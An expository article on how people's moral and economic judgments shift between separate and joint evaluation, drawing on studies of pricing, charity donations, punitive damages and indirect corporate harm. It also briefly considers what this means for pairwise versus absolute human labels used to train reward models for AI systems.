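# Joint and Separate Evaluation of Moral Cases, and What It Means for Pairwise Preference Labels

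## Judging one case and judging two

In separate evaluation a person judges one case on its own, and in joint evaluation a person judges two or more cases side by side. In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White published the first experiment to compare the two, using settlements of a dispute between neighbours. Psychologists have since repeated the comparison with job candidates, consumer goods, politicians and charities, and have often found that people rank the same two things differently in the two conditions.

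In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed the early experiments and illustrated the difference with a woman looking for a house. At first she sees several houses on the market at the same time. If she turns them all down, she must accept or reject new houses one by one as they come up for sale. The house she would buy in the first phase may be quite different from the one she would buy in the second, although her needs have not changed.

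Let s(A) be the average score that case A receives from people who see only A, and s(B) the average score that case B receives from people who see only B. Let c(A,B) be the comparison that people make when they see both cases. It is positive if they place A above B, negative if they place B above A, and zero if they place them level. A judgment reversal occurs when s(A) is greater than s(B) but c(A,B) is negative, or when s(A) is less than s(B) but c(A,B) is positive. A gap that only widens or narrows is not a reversal.

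### Three procedures

Experimenters obtain these quantities in three ways.

| Procedure | Cases in view | What the rater gives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | One | A score for that case |
| Joint rating | Two or more | A score for each case |
| Comparative judgment | Two or more | Which case is better or worse, and perhaps by how much |

In joint rating, c(A,B) is the difference between two scores from the same person. In comparative judgment, the person states c(A,B) directly. A study that compares separate ratings with comparative judgments therefore changes two things at once, since people see a second case and give a choice instead of a score. Usually the question also changes, from how acceptable a case is to which case is more acceptable. If the ranking then flips, researchers can't tell from the design alone which change was responsible. Hsee and colleagues call the number of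 cases in view the evaluation mode and the kind of answer the evaluation scale. They point out that the two are linked in ordinary life, since choosing between options requires having at least two in mind.

The kind of answer people are asked to give can affect what they prefer, even when the number of cases stays the same. In experiments by Nowlis and Simonson, which Hsee and colleagues describe, every participant saw several products at once. Participants who had to choose one favoured cheap models, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Erlandsson (2021) found a similar effect in moral choices. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* reports ten studies with 9,187 participants on medical aid projects, and distinguishes between separate rating,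 joint rating and forced choice. Raters can give two projects the same score, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Participants showed a preference for helping women over men only when they had to choose.

Experiments with gambles point the other way. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004), participants either chose gambles to play or set minimum selling prices for them, and they saw the gambles either separately or in pairs. In both tasks, they preferred the high-variance gambles when they saw them separately and the low-variance gambles when they saw them in pairs. Here the change in preference came entirely from the evaluation mode. How much the mode and the kind of answer each contribute probably depends on the material, so a study needs a joint-rating group to separate their effects.

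Studies also differ in whether each person takes part in only one condition (a between-subject design) or several (a within-subject design). Most of the experiments below randomly assign participants to three groups, one that sees A, one that sees B and one that sees both. So s(A) and s(B) come from different people, while c(A,B) comes from people who each judged both cases. A reversal in such a study appears in the group averages and does not involve any individual changing their mind.

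A researcher can instead show the same person case A today and case B next week. Hsee and colleagues count this as an impure form of separate evaluation, because a person judging B may remember A and compare the two. They treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, with most everyday decisions somewhere in between.

### The music dictionaries

The best-known example comes from Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. He asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used book store, and that they planned to spend between $10 and $50. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. Both dated from 1993. One group of students read about both dictionaries and gave a price for each. Each of the other two groups read about one of the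 dictionaries, were told it was the only one in the store, and gave a price for it.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B, the fuller one with the torn cover (t = 7.11, p < .001). Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B (t = 1.69, p = .1). In the notation above, s(A) > s(B) while c(A,B) < 0. Every student answered in dollars, so a change of scale cannot explain the result. The study compared separate rating with joint rating and did not include comparative judgment.

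The preference for A in separate evaluation is weak evidence taken alone, since p = .1 falls short of the usual threshold. Hsee tested the reversal as a difference of differences:

t = [c(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B))] / SE

c(A,B) is the average gap between the two prices in the group that saw both dictionaries, and SE is the standard error of the whole expression, which combines the variances of the three groups. The absolute value of the result was 4.56 (p < .001), so seeing the second dictionary clearly shifted the gap between the prices. It is less certain that the gap in separate evaluation had the opposite sign.

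A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of a gap in separate evaluation, where the dictionary study is weak. Hsee asked 112 students to play the owner of a consulting firm who needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades, according to Hsee and colleagues. Students who saw one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. The gap in separate evaluation was clearly significant (t = 5.50), but the gap in joint evaluation was marginal (t = 1.65, p = .1).

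### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee's explanation relies on evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge the value of an attribute without something to compare it with. A music dictionary's condition is easy to evaluate because a student knows that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries is harder, since she would rather have more than fewer but has little idea whether 10,000 is a lot.

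Suppose that a student's price for a single dictionary is the sum of an amount for its entries, f, and an amount for its condition, g. Without any sense of the usual range, she pays about the same for either number of entries, so f(10,000) ≈ f(20,000). The entries drop out of the difference between the groups, and what remains is

s(A) − s(B) ≈ g(like new) − g(torn),

which is positive. Now put the two dictionaries side by side. The student sees that B has twice as many entries, and she attaches some value d to the extra 10,000. The comparison becomes

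c(A,B) = g(like new) − g(torn) − d.

If d is larger than the penalty for a torn cover, c(A,B) is negative and the judgment reverses.

The argument implies that joint evaluation favors the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute, while separate evaluation favors the option that is better on the easy one. No reversal should appear if both attributes are hard to evaluate or both are easy. In the programmer study, Hsee checked which attribute was easier to evaluate by asking the students in the separate groups how clear an idea they had of each. On a scale from 1 to 4, grades scored 3.7 and programming experience 2.1.

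A more demanding test altered evaluability directly. Hsee asked 202 students to price two compact-disc changers. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion (THD) of .003 percent; the other held 20 discs and had a THD of .01 percent. All the students learned that lower THD means better sound. Half of them also learned that most changers on the market fall between .002 and .012 percent. Hsee and colleagues report the average prices:

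| What students knew and saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range for THD, both changers in view | $228 | $204 |
| No range for THD, one changer in view | $212 | $256 |
| Range for THD, both changers in view | $222 | $186 |
| Range for THD, one changer in view | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the market range removed the reversal by changing the separate prices, while the order in joint evaluation stayed the same. The design has a small flaw. Students who saw both changers said which one they would pay more for before naming prices, so they made a comparative judgment before the joint rating. That cannot account for the effect of the range, because students in the separate groups never answered such a question. If the hypothesis is right, a second option helps a judge mainly by showing what counts as a good value, and other sources can provide that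 information instead.

Hsee and colleagues also tested how such information affects judgments of a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given a score of 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew only that higher scores were better, average ratings rose only from 5.13 to 5.84. Students who knew that the average score was 1,250 gave 4.56 and 4.71 to the two lower scores and 6.40 and 6.84 to the two higher ones, so most of the increase came between 1,200 and 1,300. Students who knew the best and worst possible scores gave 3.04, 3.98, 6.52 and 8.30. Evaluability thus depends on what the judge knows as much as on the attribute. For example, a traveller in an unfamiliar country may understand what $50 is without knowing whether it is a good price for a hotel room there.

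*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) later extended the idea to explain when people respond to differences in something they care about, and when they mispredict how much they or others will respond. Erlandsson, following work by Li and Hsee, explains that in moral cases an attribute can be easy to compare and still carry little weight if people think it should not influence the decision. The number of patients a project can save is hard to evaluate alone, but most people accept it as a good reason once they can compare projects.

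### When less is better

The dictionaries involve a trade-off, so a buyer could reasonably prefer either. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed the trade-off. Hsee described two servings of ice cream to 69 students, one with 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and one with 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the larger, underfilled serving and $2.26 for the smaller, overflowing one. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. In separate evaluation of dinnerware, participants offered $23.25 for a set with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones and $32.69 for a set of 24 intact pieces, even though the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. In joint evaluation, participants offered more for the larger set, $32.03 against $29.70.

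Hsee calls the result in separate evaluation the less-is-better effect. The students judged the ice cream against its cup. He notes that they were not being irrational in any simple sense, because none of those who paid more for the lesser option knew that a better one existed. In another of his studies, a $45 scarf made the giver seem more generous than a $55 coat did, apparently because people compared the scarf with other scarves and the coat with other coats, a habit known as category normalization.

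The less-is-better effect has held up fairly well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the gift, ice-cream and dinnerware studies in a preregistered replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. A conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports 403 participants and effects of .99 standard deviations for the gifts (.70 in the original), .32 for the ice cream (.74) and .76 for the dinnerware (.97). Support for the opposite preference in joint evaluation was weaker, which is surprising because that preference is easier to predict. The replication is therefore better evidence for the less-is-better effect than for a full reversal.

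### Overhead costs and lives saved

Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, applied the dictionary design to a moral question. They asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to a charity. Out of every $1,000, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while Charity B spent $50 and saved two. People who saw only one charity gave an average of $156 to A and $254 to B. People who saw both gave an average of $310 to A and $102 to B.

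In a follow-up with 201 participants, two charities had the same low overhead, but one saved five lives and the other saved two. In separate evaluation they received $284 and $316 respectively, a difference well within chance. In joint evaluation they received $358 and $60. Overhead still mattered when people could compare, and a charity that saved five lives received less, $241, if 90 percent of the money went on administration. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues gave donors a reference point without a second charity. When they described the two lives as two out of every ten at risk, the average gift fell from $287 to $224, much as the market range had lowered the price of the changer with the worse sound.

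The budget in the main experiment complicates the comparison. Participants who saw one charity could give it up to $500, while those who saw both could give $500 in total. Giving more to A could therefore mean giving less to B, so the joint answers were partly the division of a budget, which lies between rating and choosing. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, kept this feature in a preregistered British replication with 250 participants and a limit of £100. Among charities that save human lives, the low-overhead charity received £79 and the other £65 in separate evaluation, but £35 and £65 in joint evaluation. The reversal was clear (t = 4.53), although the gap in separate evaluation would not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The pattern was the same but weaker for charities that save animals.

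Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people care mainly about lives saved and that separate evaluation hides this preference. They call the weight people give to overhead a bias, but concede that their experiments do not prove that donors misstate their values.

### Two kinds of label for AI answers

Companies that train AI systems collect human judgments in similar ways. An absolute rating is a score or verdict that a rater gives to one AI answer on a fixed scale, whether or not another answer is in view. A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose, so it always comes from a comparative judgment. Developers can use either kind to train a reward model, which scores answers numerically, and then use the scores to steer the AI system. Hsee described the same choice of method for a firm with two versions of a software application. The firm can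 give each version to a different group and compare their satisfaction ratings, or give both versions to one group and ask which is more satisfying. He expected the two methods to give different results. Raters of AI answers often judge harmlessness, meaning whether an answer avoids causing or helping to cause harm, and this is a moral judgment. Do the same raters apply different moral standards in pairwise comparisons of harmlessness than in absolute ratings, and if so, does either kind of judgment deserve more trust?

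## Punitive damages and outrage within a kind of harm

American juries judge wrongdoing in separate evaluation. A jury hears one case, and the lawyers may not tell it what other juries have awarded. If the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, the jury can order punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. By the 1990s critics were comparing these awards to a lottery, and Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein looked for the cause of the unpredictability. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports their results. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) had already given a less technical account of the same study. The oil company Exxon funded the study, but the researchers say it bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

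### Agreement on punishment, disagreement on dollars

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each participant read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company and had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars. The cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, for some cases, how badly the customer was hurt.

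Men and women, rich and poor, old and young, and white, black and Hispanic participants ranked the 28 versions in almost the same order on punishment, with a median correlation of .99 between groups. Women were a little more severe than men, by .37 of a point on the punishment scale.

To estimate how closely juries would agree, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each version and treated the median as a jury's verdict. They then drew a second set of juries for the same cases. The two sets of verdicts correlated at .89 for punishment and .87 for outrage, but only .42 for dollar awards. In the case with the highest punishment ratings, 95 percent of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. With 30 people on each jury, the correlation for dollar awards rose to .80.

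Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may not extend to sexual harassment or racial discrimination, because all ten cases concerned injuries from products. The members of the simulated juries also never talked to each other. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people judged a case privately and then agreed on a verdict in groups of six. Discussion raised the dollar awards. In 27 percent of the cases, the group awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand, so the median of private answers is a poor guide to what a real jury would do. Discussion also doesn't seem to make awards more consistent. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports that mock juries' awards in the same case sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or more.

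### The translation problem

The disagreement over dollars comes from the scale. The punishment scale has a labeled bottom and top, while dollars start at zero and have no upper limit. Laboratory studies of loudness raise the same difficulty, so the experimenter usually plays a standard sound and tells listeners what number to give it, which psychologists call the modulus. Without a modulus, listeners pick their own. One listener may call a sound 200 while another calls it 10, and when a louder sound follows they may say 500 and 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, even though their numbers differ.

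Jurors who set punitive damages are scaling without a modulus, since nobody gives them a standard wrong with a standard price. Sunstein and colleagues call this the translation problem and express it in a formula:

Punitive damages = outrageousness × severity of harm × translation factor

The first two terms multiply to give punitive intent, the strength of a person's wish to punish. The translation factor turns that wish into dollars and varies from person to person. Suppose two juries would both put punitive intent at 20 in case A and 10 in case B. The jury in case A has a translation factor of 50,000 and awards $1 million. The jury in case B has a factor of 500,000 and awards $5 million. The award in case B is five times larger, although both juries think case A is worse.

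The translation factor is not completely arbitrary. Participants in the 1998 study judged large companies no more outrageous or deserving of punishment than medium-sized ones. Yet they awarded an average of about $1.01 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, presumably because the same penalty hurts a large company less. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue more generally that dollar answers of this kind express attitudes rather than economic preferences.

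The translation problem does not depend on how many cases a person sees. Participants in the 1998 study judged ten cases in quick succession, and their dollar awards were still erratic. The problem also does not reverse the order of two cases in the averages of large groups, because people with high and low translation factors judge each case. A judgment reversal must have another cause that affects one case more than the other when people see each case alone.

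### Category normalization

Most people say yes if asked whether an eagle is large, and also if asked whether a cabin is small, although a cabin is much bigger. The first question makes them think of birds and the second makes them think of buildings. Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge harm in the same way. Their example is a six-year-old boy whose pajamas catch fire while he is playing with matches. He is badly burned and needs weeks in hospital and months of physical therapy. Most people readily call this harm very severe, but call the harm mild when an elderly woman slips in the bath and sprains her ankle. They compare each injury with other injuries, such as the loss of four fingers or several months of blindness, and not with a ruined reputation or a fall in the number of dolphins.

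This is category normalization, the same habit that seemed to explain Hsee's result with the scarf and the coat. Sunstein and colleagues extend the idea from words to feelings. A guest who mutters an insult about the hostess at a formal dinner may provoke more anger than an official whose misconduct does far greater harm. Category normalization differs from evaluability, because people can easily judge how bad a burn is. When they see a burn case alone, they don't consider how burns compare with other kinds of harm.

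An invented example shows how the order of two cases can change. Suppose that every harm has a true badness, h, on a single scale. The worst financial harm that people can think of has a badness of 50, and the worst physical injury has a badness of 100. A severe fraud has a badness of 40 and a moderate injury also has a badness of 50. A person who rates punishment from 0 to 8 divides h by the worst harm she has in mind, R, and multiplies by 8:

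rating = 8 × h / R

| Invented case | Badness | Rating alone | Rating beside the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fraud | 40 | 8 × 40/50 = 6.4 | 8 × 40/100 = 3.2 |
| Moderate injury | 50 | 8 × 50/100 = 4.0 | 8 × 50/100 = 4.0 |

When people judge each case alone, the fraud scores higher than the injury, because it is worse than a typical fraud and the injury is average for an injury. When a person judges the two together, she uses the same R for both, and the injury scores higher. The order of two frauds cannot reverse like this, because she divides both by 50 whether she judges them separately or together.

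In the 1998 study, each participant judged one case from a separate envelope before seeing nine others of the same kind. People who judged a case alone tended to place it nearer the middle of the scale. Among similar cases, serious ones looked more serious and mild ones looked milder, but Sunstein and colleagues found no change in the underlying moral intuitions. This is some evidence that comparing cases within a kind of harm widens the gaps between them without reversing their order.

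### Comparing injuries with frauds

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and the psychologist Ilana Ritov report an experiment on comparisons between different kinds of harm. They call one kind of harm more prominent than another if people generally regard it as worse. They assumed that most people consider physical injury worse than financial loss, and harm to humans worse than harm to the environment, though they concede that they had no formal evidence for this. If category normalization hides these differences in separate evaluation, the more prominent harm should score higher when people compare it with the less prominent one.

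The participants were 1,035 people from Travis County who were eligible for jury service. Each received one of three pairs of legal cases and one of three pairs of public causes.

| Pairs | More prominent harm | Less prominent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | A child needs hospital care after a "childproof" cap fails | A company sells repainted cars as new |
| | A surgeon ignores safety rules and injures a patient | A distributor breaks a contract and damages a supplier's business |
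| | A defective steering system injures a driver | A trustee manipulates a trust to enrich a favoured client |
| Public causes | Better detection of skin cancer in farm workers | Protection of dolphin breeding grounds |
| | Research on a bone marrow cancer in the elderly | Protection of coral reefs from cyanide fishing |
| | Replacement of lead paint in low-income areas | Protection of elephants from ivory poachers |

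The legal cases were about 200 words long. In one case of the first pair, a carmaker called Royal Motors sold 1,000 cars to a leasing company without disclosing that it had repainted them. A manager predicted in an internal memo that the buyer would not dare to sue. In the other case, a company called General Assistance made an allergy medicine whose "childproof" cap did not meet federal rules. A five-year-old girl swallowed most of a bottle, which permanently weakened her respiratory system. In both cases the plaintiff had already won $500,000 in compensation and the defendant made about $150 million a year in profit, so participants could not justify a larger penalty in one case by pointing to a richer company or a bigger compensatory award.

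One third of the participants used rating scales and the rest used dollars. For the legal cases, they either rated how severely the company deserved punishment, from 0 to 8, or set an amount of punitive damages. For the causes, they either rated how much satisfaction they would get from contributing, from 0 to 6, or named the most they would give. Economists use questions like this last one, a method called contingent valuation, to price public goods that nobody buys or sells.

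Each participant first judged one legal case and one cause in separate evaluation. The researchers then introduced the paired case and asked whether its defendant deserved less punishment than the first defendant, the same amount or more. The participant then judged the new case on the same scale as before. The researchers used the same procedure for the second cause. In each comparison, half the responses came from people who saw the injury case first and half from people who saw the financial case first.

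In all four sets of answers, the more prominent harm scored much higher when it came second than when people judged it alone. The less prominent harm's score stayed about the same or fell slightly. The interaction between the evaluation mode and the kind of harm was significant in each set (p < .001). The median award rose in each of the three injury cases and, averaged across them, went from $1 million to $2.25 million. The median did not change significantly in any of the three financial cases.

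The results for public causes followed the same pattern. People offered more for a threat to human health after they had considered a threat to the environment. Feeling less able to give after pledging money to dolphins would have lowered the amount offered to farm workers, so it cannot explain the increase. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that surveys that ask about one problem at a time favour the environment relative to health.

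Real participants judged the injury more harshly when they saw both cases and barely changed their judgment of the financial case, whereas in the invented example above the fraud was judged less harshly and the injury the same. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that people see a bigger difference when they compare the more prominent item with the less prominent one than when they do the reverse. An injury would then look much worse after a fraud, while a fraud would look only a little milder after an injury. They took this explanation from earlier research and did not test it in this study.

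### Shifts and reversals

People in this experiment always judged a case alone before they compared two, so the effect of comparison is mixed up with the effect of having already used the scale. If practice simply made people harsher, they would have judged both kinds of harm more harshly. They did so only for the more prominent kind, so practice alone cannot explain the interaction. The first answer could still matter by giving people a modulus, a reference number for later answers. Someone who has awarded $1 million for repainted cars, for example, can set the award for the injured child relative to that amount.

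A participant who answers the comparison question by saying that General Assistance deserves more punishment than Royal Motors has to award more than $1 million to be consistent. The second score therefore follows a comparative judgment, as it did in Hsee's study of compact-disc changers. Sunstein and colleagues do not report a group that gave the second score without answering the comparison question, or a group whose second case involved the same kind of harm. Simply putting two cases side by side might have a smaller effect than asking people to compare them explicitly before scoring one.

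Participants also did not rescore the first case, so each person gave one score in separate evaluation and one after a comparison. The gap between injury and fraud after comparison is therefore a gap between the scores of different people, who saw the cases in opposite orders. The paper does not report the answers to the comparison question, which would have shown which case each person thought worse.

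Sunstein and colleagues infer that the outrage itself had changed, because the dollar awards shifted in a similar way to the ratings. A shift in ratings alone might only be a change in the meaning of words, since "severe" can mean severe for a fraud, but dollars are supposed to keep the same meaning in every case. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because by their own account jurors have no fixed way of turning outrage into dollars. A person might therefore use dollars as loosely as words until the first case gives her a reference point.

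The authors use the term judgment reversal for any case in which people feel a need to adjust or reverse separate judgments once they consider them together. The stricter definition used here requires the order to change. Let s(I) and s(F) be the scores for the injury and the financial case in separate evaluation, and let j(I) and j(F) be the scores after comparison. The reported tests establish that

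[j(I) − j(F)] − [s(I) − s(F)] > 0,

which means that comparison moved the injury upward relative to the financial case. A strict reversal also requires s(I) < s(F) and j(I) > j(F). The paper reports no test of whether the financial cases outscored the injuries in separate evaluation, and the hypothesis did not require it. All four results are therefore shifts. The rise from $1 million to $2.25 million would be part of a reversal only if the financial cases had drawn more than $1 million when people judged them alone.

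Strict reversals may be more likely in real courts, where compensation varies. Sunstein and colleagues cite average awards of $14.8 million in fraud cases and $1.6 million in medical malpractice cases. Jurors who have no modulus tend to anchor on the compensatory award, which moves their own figure closer to it. A fraud with $10 million in compensation might therefore draw higher punitive damages than an injury with $500,000 when jurors judge each case alone, but lower damages when they compare the two and give more weight to the kind of harm. Sunstein and colleagues mention preliminary, unpublished evidence for this prediction. In his 2024 retrospective, Sunstein repeats that outrage is specific to a category and that people might reject the resulting pattern of awards if they saw it, but he reports no new experiment on comparisons between kinds of harm.

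### Real awards

The *Stanford Law Review* published the article in 2002 with three critiques. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) summarise and answer the objections.

The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the statistician Martin Wells tested the theory on real awards. They predicted that juries, because they see only one case, would set punitive damages at about the same ratio to compensation whatever the harm. The kind of harm would affect judges' awards more, because judges see many kinds of cases. They also made the surprising prediction that, relative to compensation, judges would award higher punitive damages than juries for bodily injury. The data supported all three predictions, though the critics called the support modest.

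Sunstein and colleagues reply that modest support is impressive because the tests were so crude. For example, compensation measures harm but not outrageousness, and the cases without bodily injury may include prominent wrongs such as racial discrimination. They add that nobody has shown that judges spontaneously compare a case with others of a different kind. This also weakens their own position, because if judges do not make such comparisons, something else must explain why their awards differ from those of juries. Courts do not assign cases to judges and juries at random, so the cases may differ.

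Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells also argued that punitive damages are fairly predictable, since the compensatory award explains 46 to 47 percent of their variation. Sunstein and colleagues answer that this figure refers to the logarithm of the award, which compresses large differences. On a base-ten scale, $10,000 and $1 million are only two units apart, though the defendant pays $990,000 more. They add that predictable awards can still be incoherent. If punitive damages follow compensation closely, financial cases will predictably draw larger awards than injuries, even if most people would consider the injuries worse.

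The critics' broadest objection was that a legal system full of incoherent awards would be close to collapse, and the American system was not. Sunstein and colleagues reply that people rarely notice incoherence between kinds of harm and do not mind it much when someone points it out. They imagine a presidential candidate who proves in a speech that some punitive awards are far too low compared with others, and they doubt that anyone would care. This explains why the system survives, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that people would reject their own separate judgments if they saw the whole pattern. The experiment cannot resolve this, because nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to change their first award.

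Federal penalties raise a similar question. In 2001 the maximum civil penalty for a serious violation of workplace safety rules was $7,000, while illegally importing a wild bird could cost $25,000. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese objected that the maximum penalty alone reveals little, since states may add their own penalties and agencies may enforce one law more often than another. Sunstein and colleagues agree, but doubt that anyone considered all this when setting the amounts. Even if they are right, the penalties are weak evidence for category normalization, because they attribute the mismatch mainly to the translation problem and suspect that political pressure kept the workplace penalties low.

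### Whether coherence improves a judgment

The legal scholar Mark Kelman accepted that judgments shift but questioned whether the shift is an improvement. According to the reply, he argued that people sometimes judge better when they keep to one category, giving the example of how a parent should respond to a child's misbehaviour. He regarded equal treatment across cases as one value among several, and thought a society might sacrifice it to avoid punishments that are too harsh or too lenient. He also doubted that punitive damages should rest on outrage at all.

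Sunstein and colleagues concede most of this. They deny having called category-bound judgments irrational or always inferior, and say only that most people, in most conditions, will have more confidence in judgments made with a wider range of cases in view. They also accept that an incoherent system may be better than one that is consistently unjust. They propose only to correct the most obvious anomalies. The experiment gives even this proposal limited support, since it did not measure confidence or include an independent standard for the right award. It shows that comparison increased the awards for injury. Whether $2.25 million or $1 million is closer to what General Assistance deserved depends on what punitive damages are for.

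### Who picks the comparison case

If reading about one financial case can more than double the award for an injury, then whoever picks the comparison case can influence the award. Sunstein and colleagues therefore reject simply showing jurors other cases. A small set would be arbitrary and open to manipulation, and a large set would overwhelm the jury. They point out that the deaths of buffaloes may seem a small problem beside human deaths and a large one beside damage to plants, so a single comparison can make a judgment worse. They would prefer people to consider many kinds of harm at once, and suggest that judges could compare awards explicitly or an agency could draw up a schedule of penalties.

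A broader set of cases would not remove disagreement. Sunstein and colleagues report that people agree less when ranking harms of different kinds than when ranking harms of the same kind. For instance, it is hard to say whether an act that causes one person to lose four fingers is worse than one that kills 10,000 migratory birds. Someone would still have to decide which cases to include and how to weigh them.

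The experiment is better evidence that a comparison can raise an award than that it can lower one. Injury awards rose sharply after a financial case, but financial awards did not fall significantly after an injury case. A plaintiff's lawyer who could mention a lesser kind of harm might therefore gain more than a defence lawyer who could mention a greater one. However, each case was always paired with the same other case, so the results do not show how much the award would change with a different comparison.

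## Indirect harm: a price rise passed through another company

Sunstein and colleagues found that people awarded more for an injury after considering a fraud, but did not show that the comparison changed which case people thought was worse. Experiments on companies that cause harm through other companies give better evidence of a strict reversal. The sale of two cancer drugs inspired these experiments.

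In 2005 Merck sold the rights to Mustargen and Cosmegen, two slow-selling cancer drugs, to a smaller company, Ovation, which then raised the prices. A two-week dose of Mustargen went from $77.50 to $548.01, according to *New York Times* figures repeated in Reason's *Drug Companies Push For Price Controls—Again*. Ovation said it needed the money for new manufacturing facilities and research on rare diseases. But Merck was still making the drug, as KCRW's radio programme *Prescription Drug Prices in Free Market America* noted at the time.

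Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, thought it likely that Merck had foreseen the increase and shared in the profits, though they conceded that the sale may have been innocent. They wanted to know whether people judge a company more leniently when another company carries out the harmful act, an arrangement they call indirect agency. Stanley Milgram had found in a variant of his obedience experiments that people were more willing to have a victim shocked if someone else gave the shocks. Paharia and colleagues studied how outsiders judge the people who give such orders.

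### A drug, a building site and a power plant

In Experiment 1A, company X made a cancer drug for $2.50 a pill and sold it for $3. In the direct version, X raised the price to $9, which made the drug worth $10 million more to the company. In the indirect version, X sold the rights for $12 million to a smaller company, Y, which raised the price to $15 to recoup its costs. Patients paid more in the indirect version.

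The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to read the direct version, the indirect version or both. People who read one version answered "how unethical do you think company X's behavior was in this decision?" on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read both answered "In which case would the behavior of company X have been more unethical?" on a scale from −5 (the direct price rise was much worse) to 5 (the sale was much worse).

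In separate evaluation, the direct price rise scored 6.85 and the sale 5.05 (t = 3.13, p < .005). In joint evaluation, the order reversed, and people on average considered the sale worse, with a mean answer of 0.94 (t = 2.88, p = .005). Both differences were significant, but 0.94 is a mild leaning on a scale that runs to 5. The answers also varied so widely (a standard deviation of 2.76) that some people who saw both versions must have thought the direct price rise worse.

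Paharia and colleagues repeated the design with two other businesses. In experiment 1B, a well-known developer owned land that contained toxic substances. A full clean-up would have cost $30 million and added only $10 million to the land's value. The developer either cleaned up 40 percent of the waste and built housing, or sold the land to a lesser-known developer who built housing without any clean-up. In experiment 1C, an electricity company either turned down the pollution controls at its coal plant or sold the plant to a company that turned them down further. The table gives the average scores. In the separate columns, higher numbers mean more unethical. In the last column, positive numbers mean that the indirect act was judged worse.

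| Case | Harm in the direct version | Harm in the indirect version | Direct, alone | Indirect, alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug (150 people) | Price rises to $9 | Price rises to $15 | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Toxic land (165 people) | 60 percent of the waste remains | All the waste remains | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Coal plant (69 people) | 25 percent more pollution | 75 percent more pollution | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

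Every difference in the table was significant, so all three cases meet the strict definition of a judgment reversal. The coal plant case produced by far the strongest leaning in joint evaluation, perhaps because its two versions state the harm as percentages, which are easy to compare. However, only 21 people saw both versions.

### The same harm in every version

The indirect act did more harm in all three cases, so these experiments cannot show how people judge indirectness itself. In experiments 2A and 2B, Paharia and colleagues returned to the cancer drug and had the price rise to $9 in every version. They also tested two obvious excuses for a company that sells the rights to a drug, namely that it did not know the buyer would raise the price and that it had no control over the buyer.

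In the first of four versions, X raised the price itself. In the second, it sold the rights to Y, which raised the price. The third added a sentence saying that X knew before the sale what Y would do. In the fourth, X kept the drug and paid Y $100,000 to sell it for $9 a pill under Y's name, so X knew and controlled the price.

In experiment 2A, 518 people from Kentucky each read one version. In experiment 2B, 43 people from Cambridge, Massachusetts, read all four and scored each. Both groups used the ten-point scale from experiment 1A, so experiment 2B is a joint rating.

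| What company X did | Separate rating | Joint rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing that the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

In separate rating, people judged X more harshly for raising the price directly than for any indirect version. Even when X hired Y and dictated the price, its score was 0.83 lower than when it acted alone (p = .03). Telling people that X knew about the price rise in advance did not significantly increase the score for the sale (p = .22).

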